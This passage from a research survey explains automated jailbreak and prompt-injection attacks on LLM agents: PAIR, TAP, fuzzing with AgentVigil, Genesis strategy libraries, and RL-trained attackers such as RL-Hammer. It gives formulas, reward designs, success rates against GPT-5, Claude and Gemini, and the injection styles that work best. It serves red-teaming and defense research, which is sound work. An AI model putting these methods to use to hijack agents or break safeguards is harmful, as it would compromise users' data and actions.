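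$$P_t \sim A(C_{t-1}), \qquad R_t \sim T(P_t), \qquad S_t = \text{Judge}(P_t, R_t), \qquad C_t = C_{t-1} + [P_t, R_t, S_t]$$

The attacker reads its conversation so far and writes a new prompt $P_t$. The target receives only this prompt, not the earlier ones. The program then adds the prompt, the target's response $R_t$ and the score $S_t$ to the attacker's conversation, and the loop repeats until an attempt succeeds or the rounds run out.

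The attacker also has to write a short assessment of how each new prompt improves on the previous ones. Dropping this requirement lowered the success rate against Vicuna, a small open model, from 93% to 87%. Removing the example attacks from the attacker's instructions lowered it to 76%.

In the main comparison on 100 harmful requests, PAIR succeeded on 88% against Vicuna, averaging ten queries per success. GCG succeeded on 56% with a far larger query budget. PAIR did much worse against models with heavier safety training, succeeding on 4% of requests against Llama-2 and none against Claude 2.

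Revision contributed less to these results than one might expect. PAIR was most likely to succeed in the first or second round, and its success rate dropped in conversations longer than 50 rounds because the attacker got stuck in a loop. Chao and colleagues therefore ran 30 separate conversations of at most three rounds each, which is close to making 30 independent attempts with up to two corrections each.

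### Branching and pruning

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, also developed for jailbreaking, explores several revisions of the same attempt. Each node of the tree holds one prompt and the conversation that led to it. An evaluator model takes over the judge's role and also filters candidates. One round has four steps:

1. **Branch.** From each surviving node, the attacker writes $b$ different revisions.
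2. **Filter.** The evaluator removes revisions that no longer ask for what the attacker wants, before they cost a query.
3. **Query and score.** The target responds to the remaining prompts, and the evaluator scores each response from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search.
4. **Prune.** The program keeps the $w$ highest-scoring nodes and deletes the rest.

The search runs for at most $d$ rounds. PAIR is the special case with one revision per node and no filtering or pruning.

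With $b = 4$, $w = 10$ and $d = 10$, TAP succeeded against GPT-4 Turbo on 84% of 50 requests, using 22.5 queries on average. With only one revision per node, success fell to 48%, even though Mehrotra and colleagues repeated that search 40 times and counted a request as a success if any repetition succeeded. Without the off-topic filter, success was 72% and the average number of queries rose to 55.4. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that irrelevant prompts can fill all ten surviving places and push out useful ones.

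### Adapting the tree to agents

Hofer and colleagues adapted TAP to AgentDojo and dropped its off-topic filter because it didn't help with prompt injection. Their attacker model receives the injected goal, a list of general strategies and the agent's transcript up to the injection. After each attempt, it also receives a score, the agent's response and any tool calls.

The search starts from three roots, generates three candidates per node, keeps at most eight nodes and goes up to five levels deep, stopping early if a candidate's average score passes a threshold. If each level is one round of branching, the first round produces nine candidates and the other four produce up to 24 each, for a maximum of 105. The paper's GCG attack evaluated almost 2,000 times as many.

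For a universal injection, the attacker writes a prefix and a suffix that fit around any injected goal. The program tries each candidate on the 18 training cases and gives the attacker the mean score and the success rate. GPT-5-mini served as evaluator throughout, and the researchers compared two attacker models:

| Target | Injection | ASR with GPT-5-mini as attacker | ASR with GPT-5 as attacker |
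|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Single-task | 36.6% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Universal | 10.7% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 | Single-task | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5 | Universal | 0.4% | 4.7% |

TAP outperformed GCG on Qwen3-4B except in the Workspace domain, where universal GCG did as well or better. TAP's single-task ASR was highest in the Slack domain, at about 67%. TAP was also faster than GCG, taking about 0.6 hours for a single-task search and 2.4 hours for a universal one.

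*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher success rates for Google DeepMind's own version of TAP, close to 100% in nearly every scenario. The target was a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash without defenses against injection. The injection had to make the model send out a piece of private data, such as a passport number, that differed from one conversation to the next.

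Much of the difference probably comes from how the attacks were tested. Within each scenario, the user always made the same request and the injection always exploited the same function. Each attack produced fewer than 20 injections, and the researchers reported only the one that succeeded most often on the test conversations. This is a reasonable way to estimate the worst case, but it gives a higher number than averaging over searches and tasks, as Hofer and colleagues did.

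### Equal averages, unequal coverage

Single-task and universal injections had almost the same attack success rate against GPT-5, 4.5% and 4.7%. But within four attempts, the single-task attack succeeded on about 14% of the 80 cases and the universal attack on 30%.

Each case had 24 trials, from four searches with six evaluations each. If one success in these trials is enough for a case to count, all the successes come from about 11 cases for the single-task attack and 24 for the universal one. The average success rate within those cases is then

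$$\frac{0.045}{0.14} \approx 0.32 \quad \text{(single-task)} \qquad\qquad \frac{0.047}{0.30} \approx 0.16 \quad \text{(universal)}$$

or roughly eight successful trials out of 24 compared with four. A single-task search fits its text to one case, so it tends to find something that works fairly reliably or nothing at all. The universal attack uses only four wrappers, one from each search, and applies them to all 80 cases, where they work occasionally but more widely. An attacker with one attempt would do equally well with either. An attacker who can keep sending e-mails would reach about twice as many cases with the universal injections.

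At least half of the cases that a universal wrapper broke must have withstood every single-task injection. A single-task attacker could have written the same wrapper, so on these cases the single-task search failed to find an attack that existed. This is possibly because almost every attempt on a single hard case gets a low score, which gives the attacker little to guide its revisions. When a wrapper works on a few of the 18 training cases, a universal attacker can revise it to work on more.

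### Errors in the evaluator's scores

The evaluator that Hofer and colleagues used caught every real success on every target. On Qwen3-4B, however, only 52.3% of the attacks it marked as successful had succeeded, and 53.1% of all its judgments were correct.

These figures make it possible to work out how often it declared success. With no missed successes, every wrong verdict was a false alarm, so false alarms made up 46.9% of the attempts. If $s$ is the share of attempts that really succeeded,

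$$\frac{s}{s + 0.469} = 0.523 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s \approx 0.51$$

The evaluator therefore marked about 98% of attempts as successful. Marking all of them as successful would have given almost the same precision, so its verdicts on this target carried very little information.

The evaluator was more useful on GPT-5, although only 29.4% of the declared successes were real. Its overall accuracy was 85.9%, and the same calculation shows that about 6% of attempts succeeded and about 20% were declared successes. That 20% included all the real successes.

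The search method may partly explain the result on Qwen3-4B. TAP keeps the candidates that the evaluator rates highly and stops when one scores high enough. If the comparison used finished injections, most of them had already scored high enough to stop the search. In that case, the false alarms mean that almost half of the attempts used an injection that the search had accepted too early.

A more exact score is hard to design. Shi, Lin and colleagues found that grades from a model didn't help with this kind of attack, because the agent either makes the right function call or doesn't. They replaced the grades with edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn the agent's output into the call the attacker wants. A call to the right function that lacks the private data then scores better than an unrelated response, so the search can build on it.

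In their Actor-Critic attack, one model writes injections and another suggests improvements, based on the probabilities that the target gives to two fixed outputs:

$$\text{score} = \text{mean } \log P(\text{token of the wanted call}) - \text{mean } \log P(\text{token of a refusal})$$

This score can rise because the particular refusal becomes less likely, even if the call the attacker wants becomes no more likely. Shi, Lin and colleagues report that the score predicts success poorly, especially when both outputs are unlikely, and that the search converges slowly as a result.

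In jailbreaking, the judge's errors also affect the published success rate, because no program can check whether a text is harmful. GPT-4 agreed with human annotators more often than the other judges that Chao and colleagues tested, but it labeled 16% of the harmless responses as jailbreaks. They chose Llama Guard, which mislabeled 7% of the harmless responses but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. For agents, AgentDojo checks with code whether an attack succeeded, so the evaluator's errors weaken the search but don't inflate the reported ASR.

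### The attacker model's ability and willingness

Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as attacker helped universal injections far more than single-task ones. On Qwen3-4B, universal ASR rose from 10.7% to 45.2%, while single-task ASR rose from 36.6% to 44.6%. Hofer and colleagues explain that a weaker attacker can write an injection that works on one task but has trouble finding a pattern that works across many. This is plausible, but each universal figure depends on just four wrappers, so one bad search affects a quarter of all trials.

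A search can also fail because the attacker model refuses to write an injection. Hofer and colleagues found that some outputs were empty, some contained a refusal in place of the injection, and some were properly formatted but warned the agent about the attack. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker, empty outputs and refusals made up about 47% of outcomes in the first version of the experiment and about 23% after the researchers revised the set-up. GPT-5 refused less often, so the comparison between the two attackers partly reflects their willingness to write injections, not just their skill.

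PAIR's results show a similar effect. Chao and colleagues tried three attacker models on Vicuna, and the largest, GPT-3.5, was the least successful. Its success rate was 69%, compared with 78% for Vicuna itself and 88% for Mixtral. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 did worse because of its safety training and its difficulty keeping to the required output format.

A low ASR may therefore mean that the attacker was weak or unwilling, or that the target could not carry out the injected goal. TAP and Actor-Critic succeeded less often on Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite than on the larger Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) attributes this to the smaller model's lower capability rather than to greater resistance.

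### What works on weak and strong targets

Hofer and colleagues found two broad types of successful injections. Coercive injections try to override the user's task, for example by claiming an administrator's authority. Against Qwen3-4B, a generic coercive injection often succeeded at the first level of the tree, after only one or two candidates. These successes involved hardly any search and mainly reflect how well GPT-5 writes an injection on its first try.

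When GPT-5 was the target, it tended to ignore such claims and continue with the user's task. The injections that worked on it fitted into that task. Some resembled the document the agent expected to find and included the attacker's action as a normal part of it. Others presented the action as something the agent had to do before it could finish the user's request. In one example, GPT-5 was processing a bill and noticed that the account number looked unusual. It asked for confirmation but still included the attacker's payment details in its plan.

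Many attacks on GPT-5 failed because the agent asked a clarifying question instead of acting. The attacker isn't part of the conversation and cannot answer, so the attack usually ends there.

This distinction comes from reading examples, and Hofer and colleagues don't report how many successes belonged to each type. It also doesn't explain why a universal wrapper matched the ASR of injections tailored to each case on GPT-5, since the wrapper is written without knowing the user's task and can't fit it closely. Perhaps a wrapper can present any action in general terms as a required step, which would work on many tasks but not very reliably.

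### Revising or starting again

An attacker with a fixed query budget can either revise one attempt repeatedly or write a new one each time (best-of-N sampling). *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using an internal OpenAI model as the attacker. The model was "helpful-only", meaning it lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and its weights stayed fixed.

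The tasks involved direct prompt injection. A system or developer message gave the target, a GPT-5-series model, a rule to follow, and the attacker filled in a less privileged message that tried to make the target break it. The attacker made either $N$ independent attempts or $N$ attempts in sequence, seeing the result of each before writing the next. In both conditions, it succeeded on more tasks when it had more queries. For the same number of queries, the attacker succeeded on a larger share of tasks when it could revise, and this advantage grew with the number of queries.

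A small change to the formula for success within $k$ attempts shows how this can happen. Let $p_{i,t}$ be the chance that attempt $t$ succeeds on task $i$ after all the earlier ones have failed. The chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

$$1 - \prod_{t=1}^{N} \big(1 - p_{i,t}\big)$$

With independent attempts, $p_{i,t}$, the chance that attempt $t$ succeeds on task $i$, is the same for every $t$. Attacks on the easy tasks succeed early, so further attempts go mostly to tasks where this chance is close to zero. An attacker that revises its injections can raise $p_{i,t}$ on those tasks if it learns from its failures. If it keeps revising a bad idea, $p_{i,t}$ falls and independent attempts would work better.

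That may be why PAIR gained so little from long conversations. Its attackers were models from 2023, which eventually repeated themselves, and Vicuna was easy enough to break that most successes came early. The attacker in the OpenAI experiment was newer, and it could edit its previous attack as a file, write programs that generated variants, and see the target's full response, in some cases with token probabilities. The advantage of revision may depend on this richer feedback. Attackers that make the same number of queries may also use different amounts of compute, since one that revises has to read a growing record.

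A second comparison by Wallace and colleagues is closer to agent hijacking. They used scenarios from a late-2025 public competition on indirect prompt injection, with GPT-5.1 as the target. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single injection without querying the target, its average ASR was about the same as the human competitors'. With access to the target, it did considerably better. The comparison shows that an attacker model without special training can match human testers and benefits from seeing how the target responds, but it doesn't separate the effect of revision from that of extra attempts.

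Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent and let it apply what it learned on one task to the next. On the easier tasks, it did about as well as GPT-Red, an attacker that OpenAI had trained for this work. It then stalled on the harder ones, while GPT-Red continued to find successful injections.

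## Fuzzing and evolutionary search

TAP keeps only the best candidates after each round, while other methods keep a growing pool of candidates, including mediocre ones, and can return to any of them later. These methods draw on fuzzing, a software testing technique, and on evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of solutions by repeatedly varying and selecting them.

### From crashing programs to hijacking agents

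Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs to find some that make it fail. The tester doesn't need the source code. Barton Miller and colleagues published an early fuzzing study, on Unix utilities, in 1990. Many modern fuzzers start from a pool of ordinary inputs, called seeds. The fuzzer picks a seed, alters it (for instance, by changing a few bytes or splicing in part of another seed) and runs the program. A crash reveals a bug. If the program doesn't crash but executes code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds the altered input to the pool. This technique, called coverage guidance, lets the fuzzer make progress between crashes.

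In fuzzing for agents, each seed is an injection, usually a template with a gap for the injected goal. A language model alters the seeds, because random changes to characters would mostly produce gibberish. The fuzzer then runs the agent and looks for a hijacking instead of a crash. Code coverage has no direct equivalent, since a black-box attacker can't see what an injection does inside the model.

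### How AgentVigil works

Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTVIGIL*, built a fuzzer for black-box agents, which they had first released as AgentFuzzer. They assume that the attacker can run the same agent on tasks similar to the victim's, but learns only whether each attempt succeeded. The search runs as follows:

1. **Fill the pool.** The researchers collect templates from published attacks, online sources and their own experience. Placeholders for the model's name, the user's task and the injected goal let one seed fit any combination of task and goal. The program tests each template to get its first score.
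2. **Select.** A formula picks the seed to work on next.
3. **Mutate.** A small model, GPT-4o-mini, applies one of five operations at random: shorten the seed, expand it, rephrase it, write something new in a similar style, or combine two seeds.
4. **Run and score.** The program tries the new seed on a sample of task-goal combinations.
5. **Return to the pool.** The new seed joins the others, along with a record of the seed or seeds it came from.

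Suppose the program tests seed $s$ on $n$ combinations and hijacks the agent in $h_s$ of them, including $h_s^{\text{new}}$ that no earlier seed had broken. The score is

$$\text{score}(s) = \frac{h_s}{n} + \lambda\,\frac{h_s^{\text{new}}}{n}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the value of breaking new cases. The first term turns a series of yes-or-no results into a graded measure, since a seed that works on three combinations out of 20 beats one that works on a single combination. The second is a substitute for code coverage. It also favors seeds tested early, when nearly every success is new.

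Both terms count only successes, so the score stays at zero until an injection works, no matter how close the failed attempts came. Wang and colleagues rely on the initial templates to get the search to its first success.

To choose the next seed, the program computes

$$\text{value}(s) = \text{score}(s) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(V+1)}{v_s+\varepsilon}}$$

and takes the seed with the highest value, or the top two if it is going to combine them. Here $v_s$ is the number of tests so far on descendants of $s$, $V$ is the sum of these counts over the whole pool, and $\varepsilon$ is a constant that prevents division by zero. The score stands for exploitation, meaning more work on what has already succeeded. The square root stands for exploration. It is largest for seeds that the program has rarely tried to improve, and the constant $c$ sets its weight. The formula adapts UCB1, a standard rule for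 dividing attempts among options with unknown payoffs.

Wang and colleagues call the procedure Monte Carlo tree search because the program stores the seeds as a family tree. AgentVigil uses a simplified form of the method. Normally a node's value reflects the results of everything below it in the tree, but AgentVigil passes only the visit counts upward. A seed's value therefore does not rise when its descendants succeed, and each descendant enters the pool based on its own results.

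### The selection rule over two rounds

In this example, seeds A, B and C have invented scores of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10, with $c = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$. The program adds one mutated seed per round. The table shows each seed's value when the program makes its choice.

| Seed | Score | Value in round 1 | Value in round 2 | Value after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | **0.40** | 0.69 | 0.77 |
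| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | **0.72** | 0.67 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| A's offspring | 0.20 | – | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| B's offspring | 0.45 | – | – | **0.97** |

In round 1 the program hasn't mutated anything, so every exploration bonus is zero and it picks A, which has the highest score. A's offspring scores 0.20, worse than A. Because A has now been visited once, its bonus is only 0.29, compared with 0.42 for the unvisited seeds. This difference puts B ahead in round 2 despite its lower score, whereas a program that always chose the highest score would have picked A again.

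B's offspring then succeeds on six of 20 combinations, three of them new, and scores $0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45$. It becomes the clear choice for the next round. C's value has risen from 0.10 to 0.62 even though its score has not changed, so the program would eventually try C as well.

The constants strongly affect which seeds the program chooses. If $\varepsilon$ were close to zero, the bonus for an unvisited seed would be so large that, from round 2 on, the program would always choose one it had never mutated.

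### What the search added

Wang and colleagues ran the search on AgentDojo against OpenAI's o3-mini, using 142 combinations of user task and injected goal and keeping another 173 for testing. The search lasted ten rounds and added three seeds per round. The researchers then took the five highest-scoring seeds and counted a combination as broken if any of the five worked, so the results are closer to success within five attempts than to a single-attempt ASR.

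By this measure, the five seeds broke 71% of the combinations used in the search and 65% of those held back, compared with 38% and 34% for AgentDojo's hand-written attacks. The collected templates already broke 63% of the search combinations before any mutation, so about three-quarters of the improvement over AgentDojo's attacks came from gathering better templates. The search added the remaining eight percentage points.

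The second benchmark, VWA-adv, tests agents that work on websites using both text and images. With GPT-4o as the target and ten new seeds per round, the success rate rose from 54% for the collected templates to 70% by the end of the search, but the paper's table gives 60% for the five selected seeds. The benchmark's own attacks reached 36%. Some of the benchmark's goals only require the agent to believe something false about an item, such as its color, while others redirect the agent to a different action. On the held-back tasks, AgentVigil succeeded on 76% of the first kind and 42% of the second.

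Results also depended on the model. Seeds found on o3-mini succeeded on 43% of AgentDojo's held-out combinations against GPT-4o-mini, 19% against GPT-4o and 4% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The hand-written attacks did slightly better against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In an ablation on AgentDojo, the search stopped improving after about four rounds when it started from the benchmark's own attacks instead of the collected templates. It progressed markedly more slowly when it chose seeds at random instead of by the formula. This second test removed both the scoring and the selection rule, so it doesn't show whether the exploration bonus works better than taking the seed with the highest score.

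The best evidence that the search helps comes from a defended agent, whose software repeated the user's instructions after every tool call. The seeds found earlier broke only 12% of combinations on this agent, compared with 21% for the hand-written attacks. When Wang and colleagues ran the search again on this agent, they reached 74%. Some of this gain may come from other templates in the initial pool, but it is much larger than the eight points the search added without the defense.

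They also tried the injections outside the benchmarks' scoring, on a local copy of a shopping site. While a web agent was looking up a screen protector for the user, a customer review containing one of the injections led it to open an address chosen by the attacker.

### Evolution with richer feedback

AgentVigil uses a small model to rewrite a seed, without information about why the seed failed. Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search uses a much stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with its maximum reasoning budget, and gives it far more information. Its prompt states the injected goal and the tool calls that would achieve it. At each step, the model also receives a selection of earlier candidates, with their scores and a description of how the target responded, and writes eight new ones. The researchers found log-probabilities unhelpful as a score and chose written feedback, which a critic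 model also converts into a number.

Nasr and colleagues also manage the pool differently. They built on OpenEvolve, an open-source version of a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs, and use an algorithm called MAP-Elites to decide which candidates to keep. MAP-Elites divides the pool into a grid, here by candidate length and a measure of diversity, and keeps only the best candidate in each cell. If the pool kept only the highest scores, variants of a long injection that scores 9 would soon crowd out a short one that scores 6. In the grid, the short one stays as long as no other candidate in its own cell beats it. The program also maintains several separate populations, called islands, and gives the mutating model some randomly chosen candidates alongside the best ones.

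Nasr and colleagues used this search mainly to attack agents with published defenses. They have not released the code, so Chen and colleagues wrote their own version from the description. In their comparison, an attacker they had trained by reinforcement learning did better than this version.

### Evolving strategies instead of texts

*Genesis* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) evolves attack strategies rather than individual injections, because a successful injection often contains details that are useless on other websites. A strategy is either a short description of an approach or a piece of code that builds an injection. The targets are web agents, and the attacker can change a page's underlying code but not its visible appearance. The attacker tries to make the agent perform the right operation on the right page element but with the wrong content, such as ordering a different stock from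 the one the user named.

For each new task, the system retrieves the ten stored strategies whose original tasks are most similar. A language model randomly modifies those that scored below 5 and combines the strengths of those that scored above 5. It then writes an injection, using the old and new strategies as examples. If the agent takes exactly the intended action, the attempt scores 10. Otherwise, a language model reads the agent's reasoning and actions and awards 1 to 9 points for partial progress. Finally, another language model summarizes the attempt as a strategy and adds it to the library.

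Zhang and colleagues built Genesis's library using 240 tasks in finance, medicine, housing and cooking, then attacked 600 other tasks with up to ten attempts each. Against SeeAct, a web agent, Genesis succeeded on 53.0% of the tasks when the agent ran on GPT-4o, 44.9% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 24.0% on GPT-5. AdvAgent, which trains an attacker model beforehand, reached 43.6%, 35.0% and 20.0% on the same three models. The comparison somewhat favors Genesis because its library kept growing during the test.

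The researchers also removed parts of the system, with these results against SeeAct:

| Version of Genesis | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 53.0% | 44.9% |
| Starting the test with an empty library | 44.5% | 36.1% |
| No library at any time | 29.9% | 23.9% |
| No combining of strategies | 41.3% | 35.2% |
| No random modification | 49.0% | 41.9% |
| No scores, and so neither operation | 35.1% | 29.8% |
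| No scores, but full records of the agent's responses | 50.8% | 42.5% |

The library clearly helps, but the evidence for the evolutionary operations is weaker. Removing the scores, which also removed both operations, caused a drop of 15 to 18 points, but showing the attacker the agent's full responses recovered nearly all of the loss. The remaining gap of about two points is within the sampling error for 600 tasks. Numerical scores and explicit rules for breeding strategies may add little when the attacker model can read what the agent did. This fits Nasr and colleagues' preference for written feedback.

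A library built with one model also helped against others, though sometimes only slightly. Against GPT-5, libraries built with the other two models gave 20.8% and 21.5%, compared with 19.3% for an empty library.

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Against Agent*, develop the library further. They argue that search methods perform worse than trained attackers because they start from scratch on every case. That criticism applies to TAP but hardly to AgentVigil, which uses the same seeds on all tasks. The paper's system, PIMiner, keeps a file on each strategy that records which targets and tasks it suits and when it fails. For each new case, it loads only the few most relevant files and makes about ten attempts. It was tested on only 30 AgentDojo cases, all held back from training, and succeeded on 86.7% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 53.3% against GPT-5.1 and 40.0% (12 cases) against Claude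 Sonnet 4.5.

### Where these searches stall

All these methods need many complete runs of the agent, and each run may involve a dozen or more calls to a model. AgentVigil's search on AgentDojo tested each new seed on a quarter of the tasks. If this means a quarter of the 142 combinations, the 30 new seeds took about 1,070 runs, in addition to the runs for the initial templates. Genesis could use up to 6,000 runs on its test tasks alone.

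That number is small when successes are rare. Suppose every run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. The probability that all 1,070 runs fail would be

$$0.999^{1070} \approx 0.34$$

In about a third of such searches, every score would therefore be zero. The program's selection formula would then reduce to the exploration bonus, which spreads effort evenly over the pool without guiding the search. Scoring partial progress avoids this problem, but a language model usually assigns those scores and can misjudge attempts, as TAP's evaluator did.

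Even when attacks succeed, small samples make the ranking of seeds unreliable. If two seeds have true success rates of 50% and 60%, and the program tests each on 35 independently drawn combinations, the worse seed will rank higher about one time in five. More runs per seed would reduce the error, but the same budget would cover fewer seeds.

The starting pool also limits the search. Four of AgentVigil's five operations rework a single seed, and the fifth merges two. They can improve an attack already in the pool but are less likely to produce a new kind. This is probably why the search leveled off so early when it started from AgentDojo's own attacks.

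## Training an attacker with reinforcement learning

The searches described so far leave the attacker model unchanged and store information about the target in a tree, a pool of texts or a library of strategies. Reinforcement learning stores this information in the attacker model's weights instead. Training can take tens of thousands of runs of the target, but a trained attacker can then write an injection for a new case in a single attempt.

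### Policy, rollout, reward and advantage

A language model assigns a probability to every text it could write after a given prompt. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is the policy. $\pi_\phi(x \mid c)$ is the probability that an attacker with weights $\phi$ writes the injection $x$ for case $c$, which consists of the user's task and the injected goal. A rollout is one injection sampled from the policy, together with the target agent's run that tests it. The reward $r$ is 1 if the target agent carries out the injected goal and 0 if it doesn't.

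A reward means little without knowing what to expect on that case. The advantage is the difference between the reward an injection earned and the reward expected for the case, usually rescaled. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older standard method, trains a second network to predict the expected reward. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, consider that network unstable and expensive to train for prompt injection. Most recent work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. GRPO samples a group of $K$ injections for the same case and uses the group's own average as the expectation:

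$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} r_j, \qquad \sigma_r = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}(r_j - \bar r)^2}$$

Programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The training then adjusts the weights to increase

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\phi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\phi(x_i \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(x_i \mid c)}$$

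The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability that the updated attacker writes injection $i$, divided by the probability under the attacker that originally wrote it. Training raises this ratio when the injection's advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. Clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio beyond $1 \pm \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is often 0.2, so that a single group that scored well by chance doesn't change the attacker too much. The last term is a KL penalty that grows as the attacker moves away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model it started as.

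### Why sparse rewards stop the learning

Suppose the attacker writes eight injections for the calendar entry and one of them gets the greeting sent. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875} \approx 0.331$, so

$$A_{\text{success}} = \frac{1 - 0.125}{0.331} \approx 2.65 \qquad\qquad A_{\text{failure}} = \frac{0 - 0.125}{0.331} \approx -0.38$$

The update makes the successful text much more likely and each of the other seven slightly less likely. If four of the eight had worked, each success would have had an advantage of $+1$ and each failure $-1$, so GRPO already gives a success more weight when it is rare.

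If all eight injections in a group fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from those eight runs of the target. If each injection succeeds with probability $p$, a group contains at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^8$, which is 57% for $p = 10\%$, 7.7% for $p = 1\%$ and 0.8% for $p = 0.1\%$. Against a resistant target, nearly all of the training compute therefore goes to groups that provide no signal.

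Wen and colleagues saw this happen. Plain GRPO reached a success rate of about 60% against the small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but stayed near zero against commercial models and models trained to resist injections. Where plain GRPO fails depends on how good the attacker is at the start. Yin and colleagues also ran plain GRPO on InjecAgent and got success rates of 61% against GPT-4.1-nano, 46% against GPT-4o-mini and 11% against GPT-5-nano. They used a different attacker model, groups of 15, and instructions that already suggested how to present the injected goal, so early successes were probably more common.

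### RL-Hammer: an easy target next to the hard one

Wen and colleagues found that training the attacker on an easy model first and then switching to a hard one fails. By the end of the first stage, the attacker has specialized in the easy model's weaknesses, and its injections get almost no reward on the hard one. Midway through that stage, however, it occasionally writes an injection that works on both models.

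Their method, RL-Hammer, therefore trains on both targets from the beginning. For a hard target $f_1$ and an easy target $f_2$, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the injection hijacks both} \\ \alpha & \text{if it hijacks only the hard target } f_1 \\ 1-\alpha & \text{if it hijacks only the easy target } f_2 \\ 0 & \text{if it hijacks neither} \end{cases}$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Take $\alpha = 0.5$ and a group of eight in which four injections hijack the easy target and none hijacks the hard one. The rewards are 0.5 and 0, which gives advantages of $+1$ and $-1$, so the attacker learns even though the hard target resisted everything. Now suppose one of those four also hijacks the hard target. Its advantage is 1.98, while the other three get 0.54 and the four failures get $-0.90$. The attacker still learns to hijack the easy model, but it moves most strongly toward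 the text that works on both.

RL-Hammer also drops the KL penalty by setting $\beta$ to zero. The penalty helps a model keep its general abilities, which an attacker doesn't need. Removing it also means that training no longer requires running the starting model at each step.

A smaller change is that a successful attack earns a reward only if the attacker puts its injection between special markers. Without this rule, the texts became extremely long and repetitive. Wen and colleagues also tried a separate reward for correct formatting, but the attacker learned to format its texts but not to make them work, even when this reward was small. Dividing by the standard deviation probably explains why making the reward small didn't help. If all eight attacks fail and four of them earn 0.01 for their format, the advantages are again about $+1$ and $-1$.

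Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the attacker using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They used 310 InjecAgent cases for training and 100 for testing. With eight injections per case and 40 passes over the training cases, training took about 99,000 runs of each target. The table compares the trained attacker's success rates on the test cases with those of the untrained attacker and InjecAgent's emphatic template. The easy target was another copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

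| Target in training | Template | Untrained attacker | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 1% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 3% | 83% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 72% |

The paper's text gives a success rate of at least 80% on every target, but the rates in its table are lower for Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5. With 100 test cases, each of the lower rates is uncertain by about eight or nine percentage points, so the order of the last three models is not well established. The increase from almost zero is far too large to be chance.

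To attack GPT-5, Wen and colleagues added GPT-5-mini as a third training target. The resulting attacker succeeded in 72% of cases against GPT-5 but only 29% against GPT-5-mini. An attacker trained without GPT-5 succeeded in 92% of cases against GPT-5-mini. An attacker that does well against one model can evidently do much worse against a smaller model from the same family.

Wen and colleagues report their ablations as training curves. Training on the hard target alone left the reward close to zero throughout. Replacing the graded reward with an all-or-nothing one made learning much slower and the final attack weaker. Even a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 made the attacker settle at a noticeably lower reward.

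On AgentDojo, where the agent has all of a domain's tools rather than two, RL-Hammer succeeded in 51% of cases against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The template that names the tools succeeded in 21% and 12%. Part of the drop from InjecAgent comes from the difficulty of the injected goals. When Wen and colleagues gave the agents the same goals as ordinary user requests, GPT-4o completed 63% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%. They treat these figures as an upper bound on the attack's success. An injection could exceed it by explaining how to reach a goal in more detail than the user request does, but the figures suggest that GPT-4o completed most of the injected goals it was able to complete.

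### AutoInject: ranking the failures

Chen and colleagues regard the extra training target as an unrealistic assumption about what an attacker can do, although anyone with a practice copy of the environment could run an open model in it. Their own method, AutoInject, obtains a signal from the failures themselves. The program remembers the best text so far, $x^*$. A judge model, usually GPT-4o-mini, reads the user's task, the injected goal, the new text $x$ and $x^*$. It reasons about which text is more likely to work and then answers 1 for the new text or 0 for the old one. The score is the probability it gives to answering 1:

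$$r^{\text{pref}} = P(x \succ x^* \mid g, c)$$

where $g$ is the injected goal and $c$ here stands for the user's task alone. The full reward is

$$R = 0.7\, r^{\text{sec}} + 0.3\, r^{\text{util}} + \gamma\, r^{\text{pref}}$$

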